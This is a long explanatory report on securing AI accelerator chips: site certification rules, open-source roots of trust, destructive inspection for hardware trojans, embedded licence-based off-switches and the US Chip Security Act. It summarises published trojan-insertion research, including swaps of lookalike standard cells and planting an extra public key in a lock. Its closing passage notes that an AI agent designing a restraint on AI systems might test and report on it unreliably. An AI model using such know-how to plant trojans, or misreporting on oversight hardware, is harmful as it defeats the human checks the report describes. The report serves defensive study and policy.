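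The chips in bank cards and passports hold valuable secrets, and their makers have long had them certified under Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. A licensed laboratory examines the product and the sites where people design and make it. The EU's version is voluntary and builds on a framework that 17 member states already used, according to *EUCC Certification Scheme* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

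ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) contains the kind of detail that accelerator companies keep to themselves. Its rules cover every site that contributes to the chip, including mask makers, wafer factories and assembly plants:

| Subject | Rule | How binding it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The most critical material | Two authorised people must be present for all access and every action | Recommended; a site that does something else has to justify it |
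| Transfer of secret design or mask data | The sender encrypts and signs it | Required |
| Remote access | Nobody may reach a network with sensitive or critical design data from outside it | Required |
| Versions | A list gives the exact version of every item that belongs to a product | Required |
| Manufacture | The site uses only the planned steps, in the right order, and documents each one | Required |
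| Unwanted masks and wafers | The site destroys them so that the remains reveal nothing useful | Required where the design is secret; the method is up to the site |

A site can replace even a required measure if it proves that the alternative is equally secure. For destruction, ENISA's examples are a rolling mill that cuts every edge of each die three times, or etching the pattern off a mask, with a camera recording the process.

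The two-person rule is stricter than code review because the second person must be in the room while the first makes a change, rather than reviewing it afterwards. This also makes it harder to copy a file or swap a mask. The rules also recommend that one person start an action and another authorise it, and that whoever designs the controls consider whether the two might conspire.

These rules are from version 1.1. ENISA's download page, *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024), lists version 2, from December 2025, as the current one, so details may have changed. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), a closely related text by European certification authorities, has the same two-person rule.

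Site audits can cover mask making, a stage that a release manifest doesn't protect. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements* describes an arrangement for smart cards in which the chip maker sends its mask files to a mask manufacturer and gets the masks back. An audit of the mask manufacturer can examine who is able to alter the files before the masks are made.

Like US defence accreditation, a site's certificate does not certify any individual chip. One site's security target (the document that sets out what evaluators will check), published by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2022), includes only the requirements for the target itself and for the product's life cycle. TrustCB, a company that sells such certificates, writes in *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* that manufacturers can reuse one site audit for several products.

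AI design agents fit these rules badly. Giving a model in an AI company's data centre access to critical design data over the internet appears to break the ban on remote access, so a certified site would probably have to run the model inside its own network. An agent also can't count as one of the two people who must be in the room.

The rules also have a special class for "very critical" hardware designs. They assume that stealing one would take an enormous amount of time and would probably be noticed, even with an insider's help, because the databases are so large and the tools so specialised. An AI agent that could navigate a netlist quickly would weaken that assumption by shortening the time needed. Companies may then have to monitor how much data people and programs read, as well as who has permission to read it.

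### Does an open design make a chip trustworthy?

Openness helps most against flaws that a competent reader could find. Anyone can read OpenTitan's RTL and rerun its tests, and OpenTitan's *Hardware* lists test results and the current stage of its blocks. A university group that distrusts the project's reviewers can do its own review without asking permission. Attackers can read the code too, but designers of a root of trust should assume a determined attacker will learn how it works anyway.

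Publishing a design doesn't ensure that anyone reads it carefully. Reviewers of an open block can miss a flaw for the same reasons as reviewers inside a company. Some of the security work also isn't public, since OpenTitan sends potentially sensitive material from a future certification to a security team.

A more basic objection is that customers buy a finished chip rather than OpenTitan's public RTL. The chip also includes closed-source blocks, which a vendor may develop with no outside access, and its layout depends on the foundry's confidential data. OpenTitan keeps its tape-out checklist confidential by default, though it may publish a version of it. Its milestones also call for the team to archive the design so that others can reproduce it, but according to a footnote, this process "needs to be defined". The public record is therefore most detailed for the early work and becomes less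 detailed just before the release to the foundry.

The public block is also a tiny part of an accelerator. A company could build Caliptra into its chip exactly as published but connect it so that the main processor starts even when the firmware check fails. The chip would then run malicious firmware even if every line of Caliptra's RTL were correct. Someone also has to review the connections, which are part of the company's secret design.

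A company could close some of this gap without publishing its layout. It could state which commit of the open RTL it used and let an outside reviewer run an equivalence check between that commit and the block's netlist. The reviewer would also need a list of late engineering change orders, because each would show up as a difference. The check would link the public design to the netlist but not to the silicon, which would have to be physically compared with the layout.

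Openness is still useful because it lets outsiders check a part of the chip they would otherwise have to take on trust. But a buyer should treat "contains an open-source root of trust" as a claim about the origin of one block, and ask for separate evidence about the rest of the chip.

### Policies on AI-written contributions

OpenTitan accepts code written wholly or partly by AI tools and says that reviewers should treat it like any other code. A human must submit it intentionally, so an agent may not submit changes on its own initiative. But as with SLSA's two-person rule, the person who submits the code may not have understood it. It is unclear whether Caliptra has its own policy on AI-written code.

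Projects that make open tools for chip design are often more cautious about AI-generated contributions. The Chisel project, which develops a language for describing hardware, allows AI assistance but requires contributors to review and understand everything they submit. LibreLane, a project that turns RTL into layouts, rejects code written by agents in its *Large Language Model Contribution Policy* and accepts only high-quality work written mainly by a human. YosysHQ, which maintains a widely used set of synthesis tools, asks people in its *Interim LLM Policy* not to submit any AI-generated code.

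Both stricter policies are meant partly to save reviewers' time. LibreLane relies mostly on volunteers, and YosysHQ had seen a growing number of AI-generated submissions. Projects that design a root of trust have another reason for caution, because a subtle mistake there can expose every key on the chip. But a ban is hard to enforce when AI-written code looks like anyone else's, and it may lead contributors to hide their use of AI.

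Chisel and LibreLane require contributors to label AI-assisted work, and Chisel's label names the tool and the model. If researchers later found that a model tended to make a particular mistake in encryption circuits, the maintainers could search for every change made with it. This search would depend on contributors labeling their work honestly, and for a chip it would be most useful before tape-out.

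## Checking finished chips against their design files

A signed manifest protects a layout only until the foundry accepts it, because a finished chip can't be hashed and compared with the manifest. To find out what the foundry made, someone has to open a finished chip, photograph its circuits and compare the pictures with the layout file. Researchers have done this for small chips made on older processes, but nobody appears to have published such a check of a whole leading-edge accelerator.

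### From a packaged chip to a list of differences

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware. For finished chips, the work usually goes like this:

1. Laboratory staff remove the package. Acid dissolves most plastic packages, while a metal lid over several dies has to come off in a milling machine.
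2. They often cut one chip in half to learn how thick each layer is and what it consists of.
3. They strip the layers by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions. The surface has to stay flat, and they have to stop before they damage the next layer.
4. A scanning electron microscope photographs each layer in small overlapping tiles, because it can't capture a whole layer at once.
5. Software joins the tiles and lines up the layers.
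6. Software marks the transistors, the wires and the vias, which are the vertical connections between layers.

The software can work out the chip's netlist from the marked pictures. The inspectors look for tampering by aligning the pictures with the layout file and flagging any differences.

Errors can enter at every step. Dust hides circuits, and uneven etching leaves residue on one part of a layer and destroys another part, so a laboratory needs several copies of the chip. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) cites image quality, noise and the complexity of the structures as reasons why marking the pictures accurately is still difficult, even though AI models now do it better than older software. A model trained on one chip often fails on another, and Karadağ and colleagues expect that people will always have to correct the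 results.

Inspectors can avoid much of this work by checking only the standard cells. These are small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates, that engineers combine to build a digital chip. The cells sit in the lowest layers, and a microscope can photograph them from the back of the chip once inspectors remove the silicon underneath. The photographs show whether each cell is the type specified in the layout, but they would not reveal a change made only to the wires in higher layers.

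### The red team and the blue team

In 2023 Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues tested this shorter method in a contest. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes how a red team planted changes and a blue team searched for them without knowing what to look for or where. Moos had designed four chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, so the researchers had both the chips and their design files. He could not alter the finished chips, so he altered the files instead, which worked because a comparison shows a difference whichever side has changed.

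For the 65 nm chip, the blue team joined 4,225 microscope images and checked about 571,000 standard cells. Across the four chips, it found 37 of the 40 changes.

In 24 of the 40 changes, the red team had swapped one standard cell for another. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, give the results for these swaps and compare them with their own newer method, which they ran on the same images:

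| Process | Swaps planted | Found in 2023 | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Missed by the 2026 method | False alarms with the 2026 method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

All three misses were swaps on the 28 nm chip, so the blue team must have found the other 16 changes. The team raised about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in every 3,000. Most of the false alarms came from the 28 nm chip, although *German Researchers Devise New Method to Detect Manipulations in Chips* (Tupe, 2023) seems to attribute them to the three older processes.

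Six swaps per chip is a small test. A method that misses a third of all swaps would still find six out of six about 9% of the time, so the perfect scores on the older chips do not prove that the method is reliable there.

Checking chips this way requires expensive equipment but only modest computers. Karadağ and colleagues put the cost of equipment for preparing and imaging chips in the millions of dollars. Dorschel and colleagues analysed the 28 nm images on a laptop in about 23 hours, plus two to four hours of manual review, and report that their running time is comparable to the 2023 study's. The 90 nm images took less than three hours of computing. These times exclude preparing and photographing the chips. The Bochum researchers think that a clean room and a microscope designed for imaging chips would improve detection.

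Both studies also assume that the original design contained no trojan when it left the design company. A trojan inserted earlier would be in both the layout and the silicon, so comparing the two would not reveal it, and physical inspection therefore cannot replace review of the RTL.

### Gates that look the same

The 2023 study did not determine whether the blue team missed the three swaps because the pictures were poor or because the cells looked too similar. Better microscopes would help only if the pictures were the problem. Dorschel and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by combining up to 50 pictures of each type of cell, which removes most of the noise, and then comparing the positions of the vias.

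Some pairs of cells with different functions still looked identical. The 28 nm library, the foundry's catalogue of standard cells, had five such pairs. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none, though some of its cells were nearly identical. In most of these pairs, one cell's output is the opposite of the other's.

The red team had chosen its swaps without looking for such pairs, so the method would probably do worse against an expert than its result of 37 out of 40. To show what an expert could achieve, Dorschel and colleagues changed two or three cells in the layout of a small open-source processor. The altered design treated all software as fully privileged, so any program could have read the chip's secrets. They did not manufacture the altered chip, but pictures like those from 2023 would not have revealed the swaps.

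The newer method found every swap in the original contest, but it can't tell identical cells apart either. It also did badly on the 65 nm images because it mistook bright spots for vias. The older method had only six false alarms on that chip, so it makes sense to use both methods.

The remedy with the least overhead is to have the design software avoid cell types that have a lookalike, before tape-out. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine types from their 28 nm design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A company could make the exclusion a standard setting in its synthesis scripts and record it in the release manifest.

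### How far this is from a current accelerator

According to Tupe, the Bochum team inspected areas of about two square millimetres. The die of Nvidia's H100 is roughly 400 times larger, and its finer features would need more pictures per square millimetre. An accelerator with a billion standard cells would also produce about 330,000 false alarms if the rate stayed at one in 3,000. At one minute each, people would need about 5,500 hours to check them.

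The transistors have changed too. Karadağ and colleagues could identify the manufacturing process in 40 papers. Most of these studied chips made on 180 to 28 nm processes, which were introduced from 1999 to 2010. Only four covered FinFETs, the upright transistors used in chips such as the H100, and none covered the gate-all-around transistors TSMC uses at 2 nm, in which the gate completely surrounds the channel. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that current processes cannot be properly verified.

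Private laboratories may be able to do more than they publish. TechInsights identified TSMC's die inside Huawei's Ascend processors, but identifying a die's manufacturer is far easier than checking every cell against a layout.

Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, because the 28 nm cells resembled one another more than cells from the three older processes did. They had only one 28 nm library, so this is still a hypothesis. A foundry could test it on a 2 nm library without a microscope, since it has the exact position of every via on file.

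### The last hours before mask making

In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) demonstrated on manufactured chips an attack that a dishonest foundry employee could carry out with only the customer's finished layout. They designed a 65 nm test chip with four encryption blocks, added a hidden circuit to each block in the finished layout, and had a partner foundry manufacture the result. All 25 packaged samples worked normally, and the hidden circuits leaked key data in every sample tested.

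The steps of the attack that Perez and Pagliarini could time took 1 hour and 11 minutes, compared with more than five hours of computing for the original layout. This doesn't include the time an attacker would need to find a suitable target in the layout. The two researchers were also attacking their own small chip, and a stranger's accelerator would be harder. Still, the experiment shows that one person with ordinary design software could carry out the attack in the time between delivery and mask making. Perez and Pagliarini think a destructive inspection would probably find their circuits, but they point out that the industry does not routinely do one.

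In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to harden 7 nm layouts against three specialists who inserted trojans. Even highly optimised layouts kept some weaknesses that the specialists could exploit. The contest used only design files, so it did not test whether an inspector could find such trojans in finished 7 nm chips.

For any chip that needs high assurance, Dorschel and colleagues recommend starting with authenticated delivery of the layout, strict access controls and a traceable log of changes. Given the one-hour attack, the foundry should probably check the layout's hash both on arrival and immediately before mask preparation, to catch any change an employee makes in between. The hash no longer helps during the preparation itself, but the foundry could run the preparation software on a second, separately managed computer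 and compare the two outputs.

### How many chips to destroy

Stripping a chip destroys it, so the chips that a buyer installs are never the ones that the laboratory examined. The buyer has to rely on a sample. If a fraction f of the chips contains an alteration and the laboratory inspects n chips chosen at random, the probability that all n are clean is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the accelerators have been altered, a buyer who destroys 100 randomly chosen ones to inspect them has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of missing the alteration, even if the laboratory never makes a mistake.

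| Share of chips altered | Chance of missing it with 10 inspections | With 100 | With 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | Below 0.01% | Practically zero |
| All | Zero | Zero | Zero |

If a fraction f of the chips doesn't match the design, the buyer needs to inspect about 3/f chips to reduce the chance of missing all the mismatched ones to 5%. That means 300 inspections for f = 1% and 3,000 for f = 0.1%. If an accelerator costs $30,000, 300 of them cost $9 million, excluding laboratory fees.

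The bottom row is the most relevant to layout tampering, because an altered mask prints the same change on every wafer exposed through it. One perfect inspection per mask set would therefore be enough to detect the change. The laboratory could use dies that had failed their electrical tests, because they carry the same pattern. Tampering is more likely to affect only a small fraction of chips when someone alters one of several mask sets or replaces finished chips during packaging or delivery.

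Real inspections sometimes miss alterations. If each one recognises an altered chip with probability d, the formula becomes (1 − f × d)ⁿ. With d = 50%, as with the swaps on the 28 nm chip in 2023, a hundred inspections at f = 1% would miss the alteration about 61% of the time. This figure assumes that the misses are independent, but if the attacker used a lookalike cell, the laboratory would make the same mistake on every copy, and inspecting more chips would not help.

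The sample also has to be random. A foundry with something to hide could supply clean chips for inspection, so the buyer or an outside inspector should choose the sample from normal deliveries. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, explores how buyers could organise destructive checks without relying on the manufacturer's honesty alone.

Non-destructive checks would avoid the sampling problem, but they reveal less. X-ray microscopes resolve details of 30 to 40 nm, according to Fraunhofer IKTS's *Nanoanalytics for Microchips*, which is enough for the larger wiring layers but not for the transistors. Sharper X-ray images need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes screening devices by their power use and sending only suspicious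 ones for closer examination. This may suit the small controllers in a drone, the paper's example, but a small trojan would be much harder to notice in an AI chip. One of Perez and Pagliarini's hidden circuits drew about 20 microwatts, while an H100 can draw 700 watts.

### The Oxford proposal

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), written for Oxford University's AI governance group, surveys the available protections. Its threat model covers design through manufacturing and identifies the attacks that would do the most damage. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, likewise finds that trojan risks are more common in the early stages of design and manufacturing than once chips are in use.

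Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. The evidence from published tests supports them, because each check leaves a gap:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash and signatures on the layout | A change before the foundry accepts the file | A change during mask preparation, or a trojan in the approved design |
| Functional tests | Faults that change normal results | A trojan that leaves normal results intact |
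| Power measurements | Additions that draw noticeable power | Additions too small to stand out from normal variation |
| X-ray images | Changes to large wires | Changes to transistors and fine wires |
| Electron microscope images of the cells | Most swapped cells on older processes | Lookalike cells, changes in higher wiring, and chips outside the sample |

Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend combining several protections, with the strictest checks for the products and processes where a successful attack would do the most harm. US defence guidance similarly ranks chips by the harm that sabotage could do. Neutral third parties would do the verification, using privacy-preserving methods of sharing data to help overcome the industry's secrecy. The researchers hope that shared checks of this kind could support agreements on AI even between geopolitical rivals.

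Inspection is expensive enough to justify tiers, but accelerators are hard to sort into them. The same model of chip may be used to recommend videos in one data centre and to analyse military intelligence in another, and the foundry cannot know where each chip will go. The tier should probably depend on the most critical use that a product line is sold for. One inspection would then benefit all chips made from the same masks, including those in less important systems.

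### Would foundries and designers let an inspector in?

An inspector needs the chip's layout, which is among the design company's most valuable secrets, and probably the foundry's cell library too. Images of the chip also reveal how the foundry builds its transistors. Karadağ and colleagues report that researchers rarely publish real chip images, often for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets. A post by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that a verification scheme can be reasonable for low-sensitivity data but impractical for state secrets. The layout of a leading accelerator is closer to a state secret, especially if the inspector comes from a rival country.

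Technical methods solve only part of this problem. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) tests a way for several organisations to train an image-recognition model together without sharing their raw pictures. Another approach is to train models on artificial images. Both could improve an inspector's software without exposing pictures of real chips during training, but someone still has to compare pictures of the chip being checked with its layout.

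It would be more realistic for inspectors to examine the data at the foundry, on computers without a network connection, and take away only a signed list of unexplained differences. Smart-card makers already show secret designs to licensed laboratories, so confidential inspection is possible in principle. Rival governments might want their own inspectors present, and a foundry would have good reason to refuse. The scheme therefore looks more feasible among allies, or between a foundry and its large customers, than in a treaty between the United States and China.

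An inspection could also be limited to one block. If a chip contains an open-source root of trust, the inspector can use the public RTL as a reference for that block's function without seeing trade secrets, although the block's layout would still be confidential. But an attacker who knew of this limit would put the trojan outside that block.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than secrecy if one inspection covers a mask set. If that inspection cost $5 million, it would add a little over 1% to the $400 million that Verkor's engineers estimate for a leading-edge chip project, which a large cloud company could easily pay. Checking every delivery for a few substituted chips would cost far more, so tamper-evident packaging and careful tracking may be a better use of money there. As far as the published research shows, buyers cannot yet purchase a proven inspection for 2 nm chips.

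A design company can test whoever inspects its chips by planting changes in the copy of the layout it gives them, just as it can test its code reviewers. This doesn't require manufacturing a sabotaged chip. Some changes should use lookalike cells and some should affect only the upper wiring, so that the test reflects what a skilled attacker would do.

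## Locks and off-switches built into AI chips

Once a foundry has delivered an accelerator, the release approval has no further effect, and the owner can use the chip at will. Some researchers want to build an approval step into the chip, so that the chip runs only while someone continues to authorise it. US lawmakers are close to requiring a milder measure, a way to check that exported AI chips haven't ended up in the wrong country.

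### A chip that stops without a licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits called security blocks through an accelerator. Each block does a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops doing it unless it has recently received a licence. (This licence is a short signed message and has nothing to do with export licences.) A renewal works like this:

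1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip sends the nonce to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs the nonce with a private key and sends back the result, which is the licence.
3. The block uses a public key built into its circuit to check that the signature is genuine and belongs to the current nonce.
4. If the check succeeds, the block increases its usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with every operation the block performs. At zero, the block stops.

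The chip therefore stops by default. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room without an internet connection. Licences would last for days to give the owner time to repair a broken network link.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and each block's licence were renewed twice a day for five years, the authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matched any of the old ones would still be only about 1 in 10²⁵.

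Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the total in Nvidia's H100.

### Why one chip would have thousands of blocks

A lock in a single root of trust has a single point of failure. An attacker might skip its check with a well-timed voltage pulse or rewire it with an ion beam. Petrie's design would require an attacker to defeat most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the working circuits beside them. If an attack on one block succeeds 99.9% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks is about 1 in 22,000. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Stopping a government that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal.

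The attempts would not be independent if the flaw were in the design, because all the blocks come from the same RTL. A mistake in the signature check would appear in every block, and a single attack could unlock the whole chip. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block. One kind would use a permanent counter instead of random numbers, another would use a different type of encryption, and a third would use no encryption and compare parts of a long stored secret. This helps only if the designs don't share a flaw, so different teams should write and review them.

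More blocks also make sabotage easier. A saboteur may need only one block to fail to ruin a chip's calculations, whereas unlocking the chip means defeating thousands. An accidental error in one block could also ruin the calculations. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly stopping, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one that did. Petrie expects ordinary verification to control this risk, as it does for other circuit blocks, but most custom chips need a respin despite it.

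### Requiring several parties to sign

Anyone who steals the authoriser's private key can license every chip that accepts it. Petrie's main remedy is to require signatures from several independent parties, as with a release manifest. He also suggests different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from one theft.

Engineers could build a three-of-five rule in two ways. Each block could hold five public keys and count the valid signatures. An inspector could then see the rule in the circuit, but replacing one of the parties would require new masks. Alternatively, the parties could use threshold cryptography, which lets any three of them jointly produce one ordinary signature. The block then needs only one public key, and a party can pass its share to a successor, but an inspector can't tell from the chip how many parties must agree.

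The rule also determines who can shut the chips down. If three of five parties must sign, any three can stop every chip by refusing to sign until the licences expire. If all five must sign, any one of them can do this alone. That might suit rival governments, but it would worry a hospital whose computers run on those chips.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A lock of this kind can only permit or stop computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a broader system called flexHEG. FlexHEG would let an AI developer prove that it had followed agreed rules without revealing its models. For example, it could count the operations in a training run spread over many accelerators to show that the run stayed below an agreed limit.

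A guarantee processor, which has access to data about the accelerator's work and keeps accurate time, does the checking and can stop the accelerator if a rule requires it. In the more robust version, the processor is in the path of the data entering and leaving the accelerator, so the checks don't require trusting the accelerator's own circuits. Petrie and Aarne think an outside company might build this version by modifying the network card.

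A secure enclosure protects both parts from physical tampering. For a claim about past use, an intrusion only has to leave traces an inspector can find. A promise about future use needs stronger protection, because an owner could break in openly and carry on computing. So the enclosure must detect the intrusion and permanently disable the accelerator before the owner can bypass the rules or extract the keys. A false alarm would destroy an expensive chip, so the enclosure's sensors need as much review as the processor.

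The parties could change the rules later if enough of the approvers named in advance agreed. An update could also change who has to approve future updates, so carelessly approving a single update might remove the protection permanently.

Petrie and Aarne want the system to be open source, and they want third parties to be able to check that a device works as expected and contains no backdoor. How easy it is to check depends on where the guarantee processor goes. If it is spread throughout the accelerator, it will be hard for an attacker to disable but also hard for outsiders to audit. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting it in dedicated blocks whose design the maker can publish. A separate chip would be even easier to check, especially if a foundry made it on one of the older processes on which researchers have already compared silicon with layouts, but an owner could also disconnect it more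 easily.

Petrie's embedded off-switch is one of the harder of these designs to audit. Its blocks sit among the accelerator's circuits, and he says an auditor should check the physical layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for computing or moving data. Otherwise, a programmer could write software that uses only the uncontrolled paths. The auditor would therefore need the whole confidential layout, even if the security block's RTL were public.

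Neither system seems to exist yet. Petrie draws on signature circuits and random number generators built by others, but he reports no finished chip and no test attacks on one. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, and they list a tamper-evident enclosure and a trustworthy guarantee processor as future projects. They estimate that adding the hardware to leading accelerators and waiting for older chips to drop out of frontier AI development would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, the process would finish between 2030 and 2034.

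### The US Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the *Chip Security Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, which would require AI chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. The bill would not require an off-switch, but it would order a study of ways to verify what chips are computing and to change how illegally acquired chips function.

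Later versions are slower and more flexible. Representative Bill Huizenga offered one in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It no longer names either of those subjects for study. If Congress kept its deadlines and the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the schedule would be:

| Deadline | What the Commerce Department would have to do |
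| --- | --- |
| July 2027 | Report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to use |
| September 2027 | Propose regulations |
| December 2027 | Require a mechanism for exports and issue the final rule |
| December 2028 | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| December 2030 | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to |

From the third date, a company could export a restricted data-centre chip only if there was a reliable way to check whether the chip had been diverted. This could be a periodic inspection at the customer's site, a regular statement from a US company that it still controlled all the chips, or a location check over the network. The department could also accept other methods it considered reliable.

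In a network check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so an answer after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slower answer reveals little about the chip's location, because networks add delays. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key and lets another device answer.

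Under Huizenga's June text, nothing in the act directs the department to require a kill switch, a block on use in certain places, or a location check that needs new hardware. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says a similar clause in the March version ensures that mechanisms don't affect how chips function. The June wording is weaker than that because it doesn't clearly forbid the department from requiring such features.

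The act would also not apply to foundries that only manufacture chips for others, so it would place the duty on different companies than the foundry rule does. It wouldn't require anyone to approve the layout, publish the mechanism's design or have outsiders review it. When studying stronger mechanisms, though, the department would have to consider whether they could introduce new weaknesses.

By early December 2026 the act was close to passing. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence bill with few changes. She cited unnamed sources, Congress had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote.

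### Smuggling, backdoors and the H20

Supporters of the act argue that export controls fail if nobody knows where the chips are. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The scale of smuggling is less clear. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the non-profit C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of GPUs along regional trade routes and linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies wrongdoing.

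Some supporters also hope the records could help verify a future treaty on AI. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer with no legal experience, objects that the act only allows the department to record where exported chips are and who uses them. She also points out that the act calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, so a smuggler could move chips before inspectors arrive.

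China has treated the same ideas as a threat. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a slower accelerator designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that a hidden control built for a government would also be a weakness that criminals and hostile states could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device from 1993 for which the US government kept copies of the keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could evade the government's access by forging a 16-bit checksum.

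Nvidia has been more willing to track chips with software. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an industry group that includes Nvidia, called the act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

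On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool's open-source program runs on the customer's servers, reads data about the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On its newer chips, Nvidia can also check cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. The company says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but it hasn't explained how auditors will confirm locations.

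Petrie and Aarne propose to address distrust with an open design that each side can examine. This answers part of Reber's objection, since a published lock is not a secret backdoor, and outsiders could look for mistakes like the one in the Clipper chip. But keys could still be stolen, and an open design wouldn't reassure China if the US government alone could sign the licences, or if Chinese experts could read the RTL but couldn't compare it with the silicon. A lock that rivals could accept would also need shared control of the keys and shared inspection of the chips, and nobody has shown that this combination can work on a leading-edge accelerator.

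### Who should approve the lock

A flaw in an ordinary accelerator mostly harms the company that made it and its customers. If a law required the same lock in every exported AI chip, a flaw in that lock could affect all manufacturers' products at once, letting smugglers unlock them or an attacker stop them. Companies can correct a software location check with an update, but Petrie's design builds the public key into the masks, so chips already in use could never get a new one.

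Whoever controls the layout before tape-out therefore also controls who can license the chip later. An attacker with access to the design wouldn't have to break the lock. They could add a second public key that the blocks also accept, and every test with the proper key would still succeed. The people approving the release need to look for this kind of addition specifically:

| What to check before tape-out | What could go wrong |
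| --- | --- |
| The complete list of keys that the blocks accept | An extra key gives someone else control |
| The number of signatures required | A changed setting lets one party act alone |
| The paths that the blocks control | Software can avoid the lock |
| The test modes used in the factory | A mode that skips the licence check stays available after delivery |
| The nonces sent to the authoriser | A tampered block hides stolen data in numbers that look random |

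The chip company shouldn't be the only one to sign off on these points, because it loses customers if a lock is too strict, while the harm from a weak lock falls mainly on others. Under a multi-party scheme, the parties that will later sign licences could also sign the release manifest, after their own engineers have confirmed which keys are in the layout. They would need to repeat this for every new chip, because the paths that the blocks have to control change with each design.

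Regulators would need staff who can do such work. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the act would add enough work at BIS for the equivalent of 10 full-time employees, covering regulations, licence applications, unlicensed exporters and reports. That might be enough for inventories and location checks, but not for auditing the layouts of leading accelerators.

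AI design agents would make independent approval of a lock more important. Petrie recommends using a variety of security blocks, but this might offer little protection if one model wrote every kind. One of Petrie's reasons for an off-switch is the danger of losing control of AI systems. An AI agent that designs the lock, tests it and reports the results would be helping to build a restraint on systems like itself, so people who don't rely on that agent should check which keys the lock accepts and which paths it controls.

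## Accelerators designed with AI at Google and OpenAI

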